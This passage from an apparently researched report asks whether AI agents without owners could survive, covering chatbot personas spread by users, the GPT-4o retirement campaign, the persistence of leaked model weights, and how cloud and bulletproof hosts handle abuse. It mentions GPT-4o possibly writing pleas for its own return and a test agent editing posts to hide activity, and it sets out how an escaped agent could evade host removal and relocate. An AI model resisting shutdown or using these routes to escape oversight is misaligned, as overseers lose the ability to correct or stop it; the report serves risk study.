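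The shared style has a simpler possible explanation. The model that rewrote the instructions was trying to make a belief spread, so it may only have been imitating contagious writing. The experiment also had no human participants. A short warning made the agents almost immune, and nothing suggests that a warning would deter devoted users so easily.

### Are they misguided altruists?

A commenter known as nostalgebraist objected that Lopez had described the texts closely but said little about why people passed them on. If users believe that a sentient being is in trouble and that posting strange messages will help it, their behaviour is easy to understand. They are willingly giving a kind of humanitarian aid, perhaps to something that can't benefit from it, whereas hosts don't normally choose to help their parasites. Nostalgebraist compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that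 treats the Bible as a text that copies itself through people, without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity motivate many of these users, but thought the relationship could still be parasitic. An ant infected with a mind-altering fungus, she argued, might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. She also thought that many users enjoyed a sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged. Another commenter defended her approach, arguing that claims of sentience would help a character spread whether or not they were true. Nostalgebraist replied that a theory of spread still has to explain why people choose to repeat one message and ignore hundreds of others.

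The two accounts are compatible, since a person can act out of kindness and still be harmed by what she is helping. But motives are more useful for predicting who would shelter an agent. Copying a message takes seconds, while running an agent takes months of deliberate effort, and a theory that leaves out people's reasons is little help in predicting who would keep that up.

The accounts also suggest different remedies. *Persona Parasitology* recommends keeping Spiral material out of training data and looking again at how models remember users and adopt characters. If the users are altruists, it may help more to offer them a safe place for the character. Lopez offers one, an encrypted archive of spores, and invites people to send her a character they feel guilty about leaving. In 2025 she said that, with funding, she might run the characters together as a community. That would be a form of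 hosting, but a named person would be in charge and could switch it off.

### The campaign for GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The company removed the older model without warning, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

The reprieve ended the following year, when OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

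Estimates differ on how many people OpenAI's 0.1% represents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts it at about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. Campaigners objected that OpenAI's percentage included a vast number of free users who couldn't select the model. They put ChatGPT's total user base at around 800 million, 0.1% of which would be 800,000.

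The main GPT-4o petition, which dated from April 2025, had over 13,000 signatures by 2 February 2026 (PiunikaWeb, 2026) and more than 20,000 after the model's retirement, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* Signing takes little effort, and signers didn't have to be regular users.

Some campaigners used ordinary consumer-campaign methods to ask for GPT-4o's weights, not just continued access to the model. The petition *Save GPT-4o*, created on 1 February, asked OpenAI to release the weights under a non-commercial licence. One copy of the page shows 463 signatures, though it may date from early in the campaign. On 10 February the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) demanded the weights for the text-only part of the model, restored access and a public apology. It threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on the day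 of the model's retirement and called on the US consumer regulator to investigate.

Chatbots may have written some of the appeals. Lopez's update quotes an OpenAI employee who said GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return, and who found this unsettling. Lopez wonders whether the campaign was more than luck for the model, and expects future models to learn that this tactic works. But people who use a chatbot for most of their writing would probably use it for a complaint too, so these messages don't show that GPT-4o was trying to save itself.

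### What researchers found in the protests

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the first wave, using 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, posted between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. More than half fitted none of the study's categories.

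Lai also found the language of rights in 27.7% of posts complaining of lost choice, against 14.9% of other posts. The share rose to 51.6% among posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of those. Lai treats these results as associations. The movement's press release presents them as proof that OpenAI's conduct made the revolt mathematically predictable, which a study of wording in posts cannot show.

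Few users in Lai's sample talked about moving their companion to another service. Many believed it could not exist apart from GPT-4o. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai contrasts this with the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, after which some users tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Users can rescue a companion themselves if they think of it as a character, but if they identify it with one company's model, they can only put pressure on the company.

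A much larger collection of posts gives some idea of how many users wanted independence from OpenAI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 27,560 made a specific demand.

| Demand | Posts | Share of posts with a demand |
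|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 12,748 | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42.1% |
| Recognise the rights and welfare of users or AI | 3,371 | 12.2% |
| Preserve the model long-term, release the weights or allow independent use | 976 | 3.5% |

The 976 posts in the last row came from at most 976 accounts, or 16% of those in the collection, since some people may have posted more than once. Asking a company for a file is also much easier than running a model without the company's help. Wu's figures are provisional. The reliability checks so far cover only the reasons people gave, in a sample of 200 posts, and not yet the sorting of demands.

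Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Belief that the model could feel doesn't stand out as the main motive, but the data can't show how many people held it, because Wu had no separate category for sentience and the demands for "rights and welfare" concern both people and AIs. The data do suggest that an AI can win determined defenders by being pleasant and useful.

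GPT-4o may not have been warmer than newer models. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, with GPT-4o and two newer models. An automated system scored the 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. The newer models were better at noticing a crisis, with GPT-5-mini averaging 9.20 against 8.41 for GPT-4o, but somewhat worse at avoiding unsuitable advice.

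Users may still have noticed a real difference. The test used short conversations with no shared history, and GPT-5-mini was not the model that OpenAI offered paying customers as a replacement. An empathy score may also miss things that people notice, such as humour or rhythm. But if the difference is as small as these scores suggest, a substitute that scores equally well will not satisfy everyone who is attached to the original.

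### A character, a file and a running agent

People in both episodes talked about keeping an AI alive, but they could mean three different things.

| What someone might preserve | What it consists of | What these users achieved |
|---|---|---|
| A character | A description, saved conversations or a set of prompts | Many saved characters, and some restored them on other models |
| The weights | The file needed to run the model itself | They asked OpenAI for GPT-4o's weights and did not get them |
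| A running agent with its own resources | A model, software, memory, computing, accounts and money | No reported case |

A character is the easiest of these to save, because it is only text. But it needs a model to play it, so whoever saves it usually depends on a company that can refuse to run it. It is also unclear how well a character survives a move to another model. One commenter on Lopez's post claimed to have revived the same character on models from several companies, but said that models built for step-by-step reasoning kept dropping the role. This is one person's impression, from a period the commenter described as an altered mental state.

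With a model's weights, users could run it without depending on a company, but they never obtained GPT-4o's and built partial substitutes instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some set up their own versions at home through OpenAI's API, a paid connection that lets other software use a model, and used GPT-4o itself to train them. A home program that only sends messages through the API still relies on GPT-4o running on OpenAI's computers, and stops working when the company closes the connection. A different model trained on GPT-4o's answers can outlast it, but is an imitation. Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't say how many people tried either method, what they paid or how well it worked.

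Wu notes that on 17 February, four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so it lacked later changes, including the March 2025 update that Lopez suspects set off the Spiral Personas.

These users could bring a character closest to independence by combining a spore with an openly available model on a home computer. Lopez expects characters to live on this way even if the large companies suppress them. No provider could then end the conversation, but the user would still own the machine, pay for the electricity and decide when to switch it off. To become an ownerless agent, the character would need software that let it act by itself and a way to keep running after the user lost interest, and a spore supplies neither.

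Devoted users spent months on posts and projects, neglected other interests and sometimes met ridicule. The commenter who described an altered state recalled eating and sleeping very little between April and late June 2025, and Lopez says that outcomes ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. Many GPT-4o users described grief. None of these accounts includes how much money users spent, so they can't show whether devoted users would pay the $730 a month estimated earlier for running an agent.

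Neither Lopez nor the studies by Lai and Wu report anyone breaking the law for an AI or hosting an ownerless agent. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because all three relied on public posts, none was designed to find such help, and a person hiding an agent would have good reason not to mention it. The GPT-4o campaign is also an imperfect guide to how people would support an ownerless agent. GPT-4o's supporters could petition a company that was able to restore the model within days, while people attached to an ownerless agent would have to provide the computing themselves.

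## Why do leaked or withdrawn model weights stay available?

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because its weights had never reached the public. Once outsiders have a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw it. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs, but it can't delete the copies on people's disks, and anyone with a copy can upload it again. This has happened to several developers since 2022, some after a leak and others after they published a model and changed their minds.

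### How volunteers keep a file online

The simplest way to preserve a file is to mirror it, which means putting a full copy on another website or under another account. A mirror survives the removal of the original, but its host can remove it too. A renamed copy is harder to find because a search for the old name misses it. Websites can still identify an exact copy under any name by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. But converting the weights to another format changes the hash, so comparing hashes misses converted copies.

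BitTorrent shares a file among many computers, so no central server has to hold it. The software divides the file into pieces. A downloader collects pieces from computers that already have them and uploads pieces to others, as the publisher Cognella explains in *Cognella Inc v Meta Platforms* (2026), a lawsuit over Meta's own use of torrents. Participants with the complete file are called seeders. A company can get a web page that links to the file taken down, but the participants keep their pieces and can go on sharing them.

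Suppose 40 volunteers each have the file online 10% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all 40 are offline at once is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so at least one is online about 98.5% of the time. That falls to 65% with ten volunteers and 41% with five.

Real volunteers' online hours are not independent. Suppose all 40 share the file only during the same eight hours of the day, each for a random 30% of that time. Each still has it online 10% of the time overall. But the file is almost always available during those eight hours and never outside them, so its availability drops to about 33%. However, a single volunteer who leaves a computer on around the clock can keep the file available alone.

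Volunteers also leave. In *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2009) followed 46,227 torrents from a popular website over 38 days. More than 38% lost all their seeders within the first month. Among 832 torrents studied more closely, 75% of seeders stayed for less than four hours. After the last seeder left, the remaining participants had a complete set of pieces between them in only 14% of cases. Most people who couldn't finish downloading gave up and stopped sharing the pieces they had.

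In 64% of the torrents that lost their seeders, a seeder later came back, probably because many BitTorrent programs rejoin old torrents whenever they start. On average, these torrents went 43 hours without a seeder and then had one for about 13 hours. Someone who wants to restart an AI model can probably wait two days. These figures are old and cover all kinds of files, so they are only a rough guide to how long weights stay available.

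### Leaks and withdrawals, 2022 to 2024

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, released GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a message board full of racist and other hateful material. The Gradient reports that his bots had used it to write over 30,000 posts there. Hugging Face at first left the model available for download and only disabled the feature for trying it in a browser, according to a statement by its chief executive, Clément Delangue, in the AI Incident Database. The company then restricted access and soon blocked downloads. By that time people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several were offering copies elsewhere.

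Hugging Face made its block on GPT-4chan indefinite. In a discussion on its site, *Conditions for availability*, a staff member said the company had found no way to make sure people used the model only for research. Another participant pointed to copies on the Internet Archive and posted hashes so downloaders could check they had the right file. *GPT-4chan*, a documentation page for the text-generation-webui program, which runs language models, also listed other places to get the model.

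On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Within days, CyberScoop found the model easy to download through several torrents. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to try to contain the leak, and Vice reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights.

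In one of those requests, a firm acting for Meta complained to GitHub on 20 March 2023 about a project that helped people download LLaMA (Meta, 2023). The firm believed that most of the other users' copies of the project also infringed, so GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories. The torrents were unaffected. GitHub later restored the project after a counter-notice, a formal reply disputing the claim, and Meta doesn't seem to have taken further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*.

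In January 2024 a model called "miqu" spread through 4chan and Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that it equalled or beat the French company Mistral's strongest openly released model in most early tests. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked an old model. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which may help a company find out who leaked a model but can't bring the copies back.

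Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in 2022. According to the thread *Report : Legal issue(s)*, another developer, Stability AI, asked for the model's removal as a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property, then withdrew the request. Runway later took the page down anyway, in August 2024 according to a notice by the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai.

The deletion of Stable Diffusion v1.5 from Runway's page broke software that fetched the model from there. When the user aki0327 asked for access to be restored, another user recommended a mirror with the same content. Many mirrors were available. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers one file with the same hash as Runway's and another in a converted format. The user ZXC172 duplicated Comfy-Org's copy, and the user hyliu packed a backup into a single 15.2 GB file under a different name. The model's licence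 allows redistribution, so none of them needed Runway's permission.

### What later removals add

Removing a model quickly doesn't always make it unavailable. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and they put it back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

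Advance warning of a removal gives people time to organise. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media found that users coordinated an archiving effort on the chat service Discord and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. People had used Civitai's models to make nonconsensual sexual images of real people, so the effort also kept tools for abuse available.

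The broadest study of redistribution, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), covers "uncensored" models, which people have altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. It found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions, about 2.4 for each original. Most of the people who repackaged models had not made any uncensored models themselves, so deleting an original leaves copies under accounts that its maker doesn't control.

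But much of this supply depends on very few people. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions, and one of them alone produced 36%. After the researchers collected their data, another of the three disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed versions. Garcia and colleagues say copies of those versions survive elsewhere but don't say how many. They also used an AI model to classify the files and didn't check its classifications against human judgments.

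No published study seems to have followed a set of removed models to see how long their copies lasted. The well-known cases probably make weights look more durable than they are, because a model that vanished completely would attract little attention.

Legal pressure can still work on people who are easy to identify and want to stay within the law. In May 2026 Heretic, a project that produces uncensored models, received a legal notice on Meta's behalf and removed its versions of Meta's Llama models from the pages it controlled, according to a summary of the project's statement on the website Techyon. Heretic could not remove copies that other people had already made.

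Some volunteers now prepare for removals in advance. LibreAGI is a members-only torrent site for openly published models. On 30 November 2026 it listed 33 items totaling about 936 GB, including 23 uncensored models. Members earn credit for sharing files, and four times the usual rate if theirs is the only copy. This incentive is aimed at the problem that Kaune and colleagues measured. A post on a Korean forum, *LibreAGI* (2026), found that all 30 of the original pages it checked were still online. So far, the site has duplicated models that anyone can get elsewhere, and it is unknown whether its members would keep sharing after a real removal.

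### Why people bother

Nobody seems to have surveyed these volunteers, so their motives must be inferred from what they say and do. Some are archivists. Comfy-Org, for example, keeps Stable Diffusion 1.5 for purposes such as testing older models. Others want free access to something useful. In the GPT-4chan discussion, one person asked when the block on the model would end because many researchers wanted it evaluated.

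Others set out to resist removal. Pirate Face, an index of torrents for AI models, advertises links that "can never be taken down". The claim is partly bravado, since a link is useless when nobody is sharing the file. In the GPT-4chan discussion, a company called Cynthia Systems announced that it would back up models that others might consider inappropriate or controversial, so that a few organisations could not control access to them.

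There is also a commercial motive. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist. Garcia and colleagues found 73 repackaged versions of it, made by the same community that repackages hobbyists' work. Venice.ai's customers could download the model and run it themselves, so they are paying for convenience.

People often copy models without any particular opinion about them. The most active account in the study takes requests from the public and converts models with partly automated software. Another had converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them uncensored. If someone released the weights of a rogue agent's model under an ordinary name, the people running accounts like these might copy them without knowing what they were.

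Attachment to a particular model is the explanation with the least evidence. The GPT-4o campaigners wanted the model's weights but never got them, so nobody knows how many would have shared them. They might have been unusually reliable seeders, because they wanted that specific model and would not have moved on when a better one came out.

### What wears the copies away

Large files are hard to share. Weights commonly take two bytes per parameter, so the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, needs about 130 GB. A home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second would take over 14 hours to send one copy, far longer than most seeders stayed in the study by Kaune and colleagues. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter cuts the upload to less than four hours but somewhat reduces the model's quality. With the same compression, a model with a trillion parameters would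 still take up about 500 GB and need more than two days to upload.

Hardware is a separate obstacle, because a computer normally needs about as much memory as the weights take up. In the Hugging Face discussion *1 years aniversay since model blocked*, one user had found the GPT-4chan torrent, but the free cloud service they tried had too little memory to run the model, which has only about 6 billion parameters. Volunteers favour small models partly for this reason, and 41% of the entries that Garcia and colleagues counted had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models of this size are also the most likely to fit on the cheap devices in Zhou and Freeman's replication experiments.

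Interest in models also fades. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked servers that were left open to the internet by their owners and ran Ollama, a program for using models on one's own machine. Half of the 26,087 model names it recorded were visible on 18 days or fewer, while a few, such as Llama 3, appeared on 360 of the 362 days. These counts measure use and don't show whether copies survive, since a file can stay on a disk for years after anyone last ran it. Owners can also rename a model, so a name may disappear while the model is still in use.

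Better models reduce the demand for old ones. Comfy-Org describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several generations behind, and a leaked model loses much of its appeal when developers give away something stronger. CBS News reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, claims its openly published Kimi K3 beat some leading closed models at rebuilding software projects. An ownerless agent therefore wouldn't need stolen or withdrawn weights. It could use a model that the model's developer still distributes, at least until a better one comes out and few people still share the old version.

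### Starting again from a file

A surviving file does nothing until someone runs it, and that can take more than the weights. To run GPT-4chan, for example, users of text-generation-webui also had to download smaller supporting files from the model GPT-4chan was based on. To act as an agent again, a model would also need the software, accounts and money described earlier.

But storing the file costs almost nothing and gives nobody a reason to complain, so people can keep the weights on a disk until someone wants to try again. This makes the restarts in the earlier worked example plausible even after hosts have removed every running copy. Whoever restarts the agent still has to provide or rent a machine, and investigators may be able to trace that machine even if they could never have found the file on a private disk.

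## Would ordinary cloud companies notice and remove an ownerless agent?

The simplest way to run an agent restarted from a stored file is to rent a machine from an ordinary hosting or cloud company. These companies close accounts every day for fraud, spam and hacking, usually because a payment looks wrong or somebody complains. An ownerless agent that pays its bills and bothers nobody gives them neither reason to close its account.

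### Opening the account

A new customer typically gives an email address and a payment card. The host then runs a fraud check, such as comparing the card's billing address with the location of the internet connection, and some hosts also ask for identity documents. For *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites*, Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon (2013) signed up for accounts at 22 web hosting companies, using their group's real names and their institute's billing details. Seven of the 12 large international companies asked for a photo ID and a copy of the card for at least one account, but only one did so for every account. Of the ten regional companies, one blocked a sign-up because the billing address didn't match the connection's location. Three let customers register on a single page and never asked for proof.

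These figures are more than a decade old, but they suggest what such checks look for. Most of the accounts went through without a check, and the checks that did occur often looked for details that didn't match. An agent using a stolen card from another country would probably fail them, while one using a willing person's consistent details might pass. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 RepliBench tests, models struggled to pass identity checks, though models have improved a great deal since.

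An ownerless agent could also be using an account that somebody opened honestly. If the vanished developer in Qu and colleagues' scenario had signed up with a real name and card, the account would have passed an identity check. The agent would run into problems only when the card expired or the money ran out.

### What the host can see

A cloud company can measure how much computing an account uses and where its traffic goes, but it doesn't normally read customers' files or track what their programs do. Automated monitoring works best on obviously abnormal activity, such as a flood of outgoing traffic.

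Hosting companies can miss even obvious attacks. Canali and colleagues repeatedly attacked their own test websites for 25 days, mostly in ways that free security tools could have detected. In one test, a disguised program tried every hour to contact a chat server of the kind criminals use to control hijacked machines. Eighteen of the 22 hosts blocked the connection or the program, but none warned the customer of suspicious activity. Only one host noticed any of the break-ins. It found a well-known malicious file after 17 days, but its alert left out a second one stored beside it.

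An ownerless agent would be harder to spot than these attacks, because many companies now run agents on rented machines. It is normal for a program on such a machine to browse the web, call a language model and send email overnight, and its traffic doesn't show whether anyone is responsible for it. The volunteers who found the fleet of agents on Tencent's cloud had to wait for the company to explain whose they were.

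The agent would attract attention if it scanned other networks for weaknesses, sent spam or suddenly ordered many more machines, but not if it only wrote blog posts on a single server.

### After a complaint

Anyone who notices harmful traffic can look up the company responsible for the network address and email its abuse desk. The staff should first check the claim, because otherwise anyone could take a website down by complaining about it. They should then pass the complaint to the customer with a deadline and suspend the account if nothing changes.

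Removal can fail at the first step, because the host may not receive or answer the complaint. When the malware-tracking project abuse.ch (2018) began sending automatic complaints, many bounced because the listed mailbox didn't exist or was full. Half of the hosts that Canali and colleagues tested never answered a genuine complaint. Seven of the other 11 answered by the next day.

*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) describes an experiment that tested whether complaints make a difference. It used reports of malware-spreading websites that the nonprofit StopBadware had received over two months in 2011. Within one day of a detailed notice, 32% of the sites were clean, compared with 13% of sites that got no notice. Sending a notice with little detail had about the same effect as sending no notice, and a second notice from another source made no further difference.

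For *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (2016), Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues sent detailed notices about 240 hacked websites to both the hosts and the site owners, and sent none about 246 similar sites. The notices came from an unknown individual, a university or StopBadware. Notices from all three improved cleanup compared with sending none, and the differences between senders were too small to distinguish from chance.

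| Experiment | Clean after 16 days, with a detailed notice | Clean after 16 days, no notice |
|---|---|---|
| Vasek and Moore, 2011 | 62% | 45% |
| Çetin and colleagues, December 2014 | 65–81%, depending on sender | 35% |
| Çetin and colleagues, January 2015 | 44–49%, depending on sender | 26% |

The December groups were small, with about 20 sites each. By January the attackers had changed their method so that anyone who opened the malicious file without the full link from a scam email saw only an error message. Çetin and colleagues attribute the lower cleanup rates to this change. An agent could also hide what it was doing, as the one in the AI Security Institute's tests did when it edited its earlier posts.

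These results don't carry over directly to agents. The customers in the second experiment were victims, and some may have cleaned their own sites, whereas the host would have to remove an agent. But a host has less reason to be patient with a customer who is causing the harm. Çetin and colleagues also counted suspended pages as still infected, because the malicious file might still have been there, so their figures may miss some of the action hosts took.

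Warning customers before suspending them is a particular weakness. In the study by Canali and colleagues, the one host that detected a break-in gave its customer 24 hours to reply before suspension. This works well when the customer has forgotten about the website, but an agent could reply within seconds with an apology and a plausible explanation, then use the remaining time to set up a copy elsewhere.

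In the earlier worked example, a line of copies could grow only if they lasted more than 30 days on average. If the January 2015 sites had faced a constant daily chance of cleanup, they would have lasted about 25 days on average with a complaint and 53 days without one, so a complaint could decide whether the line dies out. But most of the cleanup after a complaint came within a few days, and the sites that survived those days probably lasted much longer than a constant rate implies.

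More recent measurements mostly concern domain names, which a registrar can disable without touching the server. Phishing sites typically go down within a day, so *INFERMAL* (2025) began checking malicious domains within minutes of their appearance on a blocklist and kept checking them for a month. According to DNSRF, a research organisation, most domain abuse ends within 24 hours because the criminals abandon the site. Slow complaint handling is nearly useless against such short-lived abuse, but it could still work against an agent trying to stay on the same server for months.

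None of these studies tested complaints about an AI agent. *Survey on IP Address Abuse Reporting Practices and Managements*, a researcher's message to a mailing list for network operators, describes a larger trial that covers several thousand complaints and compares different kinds of networks. The trial could show whether hosting companies respond differently from home internet providers.

### Why hosts don't look harder

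Private companies do most of this work voluntarily, as *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* points out, and it takes staff time. The best evidence on the workload comes from records that investigators seized in 2020 from a disreputable host in the Netherlands. In *Tickets to Hide*, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) counted 1.3 million complaints over nine years, or about 390 a day, at a firm where fewer than five people dealt with customers. One automated system sent the same complaint every 15 seconds. The host notified a customer about only 2.6% of complaints. A mainstream host would presumably do better, but it too has to decide which complaints to read first.

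Industry guidelines from 2015, which Bijmans and colleagues summarise, give top priority to child sexual abuse material, followed by both attacks that flood other networks and servers that control hijacked machines. Malware and phishing come next, then spam, with scanning of other networks near the bottom. The list has no category for a customer that is a program without an owner. Staff might not understand a complaint that reported only this, and if they did, they would probably give it the lowest priority.

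A host also loses revenue when it suspends a customer, so it has the most reason to act when ignoring a complaint would cost it more. The Dutch host notified customers after 19% of spam complaints overall, but after 60% of those from Spamhaus, an organisation whose blocklist could stop email from the host's whole network. Legal liability can also give a host reason to act, as can concern for its reputation, especially if it is a large cloud company that sells to banks and governments.

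If an agent is quiet, all these incentives favour leaving it alone. Investigating costs money, closing the account loses a paying customer, and nobody is threatening the host. That would change if an AI developer told a large cloud company that one of its accounts was running an escaped model. During the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face got an outside computing provider to lock the agents out. But the developer would first have to know where the agent was.

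### Large clouds, small hosts and rented graphics processors

Large clouds have more staff and better fraud detection than small hosts, but they don't necessarily have less abuse. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found several of the largest companies among the most abused. This is partly because a company with more customers will have more malicious ones. The study also noted that very cheap servers attract both honest and malicious customers. An odd customer might stand out more at a small host, but the host may have no staff on duty to notice.

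Resellers make it harder to reach the customer. They rent machines from a larger company and rent them out again, so a complaint to the company that runs the network has to pass through the reseller. One reseller told the Dutch host, "we can't control every client", and said it hadn't noticed the recent complaints. The larger company can still disconnect the machine, but doing so may also cut off the reseller's other customers.

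An agent that pays another company for access to a model needs only an ordinary server. One that runs its own model usually needs a graphics processor, a chip that performs many calculations at once. Larger models need more of them. A compressed model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB and fits on a good gaming graphics card. A compressed trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB, so it would need at least seven processors with 80 GB of memory each, a common size in data centres, connected closely enough to work together.

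Large clouds commonly make new customers apply before they can rent graphics processors, which gives the company another chance to ask who they are. An agent could instead use an online marketplace, where owners ranging from data centres to people with a spare gaming computer rent out their processors by the hour. The owner often knows little about the customer, and a rental may be over before anyone complains. But the marketplace handles the payments, so it can stop an agent on several owners' machines at once by closing one account. Owners can also withdraw their machines, which makes a marketplace unreliable for anything that has to run continuously. An agent with a small model could easily move to another seller, but fewer sellers could supply the closely connected processors that a very large model needs.

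### Rules on who may rent a computer

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their customers, much as banks do. Blank Rome's *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer* explains that companies would have had to determine whether each customer or beneficial owner (the person who ultimately controls an account or profits from it) was foreign, and verify the identity of any who were. They would also have had to report foreigners known to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

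*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025, and it doesn't appear to have taken effect since. Even in force, the rule would have been poorly suited to ownerless agents. An agent using an American's details would have had to show only that the customer was American, and the reporting duty covered training models, not running them. An ownerless agent would also have had to lie about its beneficial owner, since it has none, but that lie would at least have given the host a clear reason to close the account.

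Congress has since focused on chips. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill that would change this, eeNews Europe reported. The bill would let the government restrict foreigners' remote use of controlled chips where it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

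The bill targets countries such as China, but it might also lead cloud companies to learn more about who uses their best chips. That would hinder an agent with a large model, though it would do little about one that runs on a gaming card.

The European Union regulates how hosts handle complaints more than how they check customers' identities. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires hosts to give people a way to report illegal content and to decide on those reports carefully. A host that learns of illegal content and fails to act promptly can lose its protection from liability. Bijmans and colleagues note that the Act also gives priority to reports from approved organisations ("trusted flaggers"). But the Act imposes no general duty to monitor customers, and an agent that quietly does paid work may not be hosting anything illegal. A host that suspends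 an account usually has to tell the customer why.

### Would identity checks stop such agents?

The best argument for identity checks is that they don't depend on a complaint. They apply to quiet agents as well as harmful ones, before either has done anything. They could also slow replacement, because if a host bans the identity behind each account it closes, every new copy of the agent needs another identity. If finding one took long enough, the delay would cancel the benefit of a tolerant host, just as high charges could in the worked example.

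An agent could pass an identity check by using the name of a willing or deceived person, but investigators would then have someone to question, unlike with an anonymous account. Checks at sign-up don't help when a developer passes them honestly and later disappears. To catch that, a host would have to ask periodically whether a real person is still responsible for the account, and an agent could try to answer in the developer's place.

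Uneven rules are a more serious problem, because an agent needs only one seller that doesn't verify its customers. A rule that binds only American companies and their resellers would leave the rest of the market open. Sellers also have a commercial reason not to check. Canali and colleagues point out that verification can drive away honest customers who lack the time or patience for it. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* says that product teams at large companies resist checks because they reduce the number of new users.

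Identity checks would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Everyone who rents a small server, including journalists and dissidents with good reasons to stay anonymous, would have to hand over identity documents, and hosts would have to keep those documents safe from thieves. That is a lot to require in order to catch ownerless agents, when nobody has yet confirmed that any are renting servers.

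The case for identity checks is stronger for large groups of data-centre processors. Fewer companies rent them out, the customers are mostly businesses that can prove who they are, and the most capable models need them. Checks could keep an ownerless agent from running one of those models itself, but it could still rent a cheap server and run a smaller one.

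## What do hosting providers that ignore complaints offer, and what happens when they are shut down?

An agent that ordinary hosts keep removing could turn to a bulletproof host, a firm that rents out servers and knowingly ignores or evades abuse complaints. Criminals have used such firms for more than twenty years. Raids and trials have exposed the accounts and working habits of several, showing that they were cheaper and more fragile businesses than the name suggests.

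### What the customers pay for

Bulletproof hosts promise fewer interruptions to customers such as phishing-site operators, who expect complaints and lose time and money with every suspension. CyberBunker, which operated from a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands and later from another in Germany, called this its "stay online policy, no matter what!" According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2023), customers could order from any email address without giving a name, and over 90% of the rent arrived in Bitcoin. Staff left about 80% of abuse complaints unread and ignored most of the others. When they did reply, they used a false name and promised that the abuse would stop, then offered to help the customer hide it. The trial court calculated that about 84% of customers used their servers for crime.

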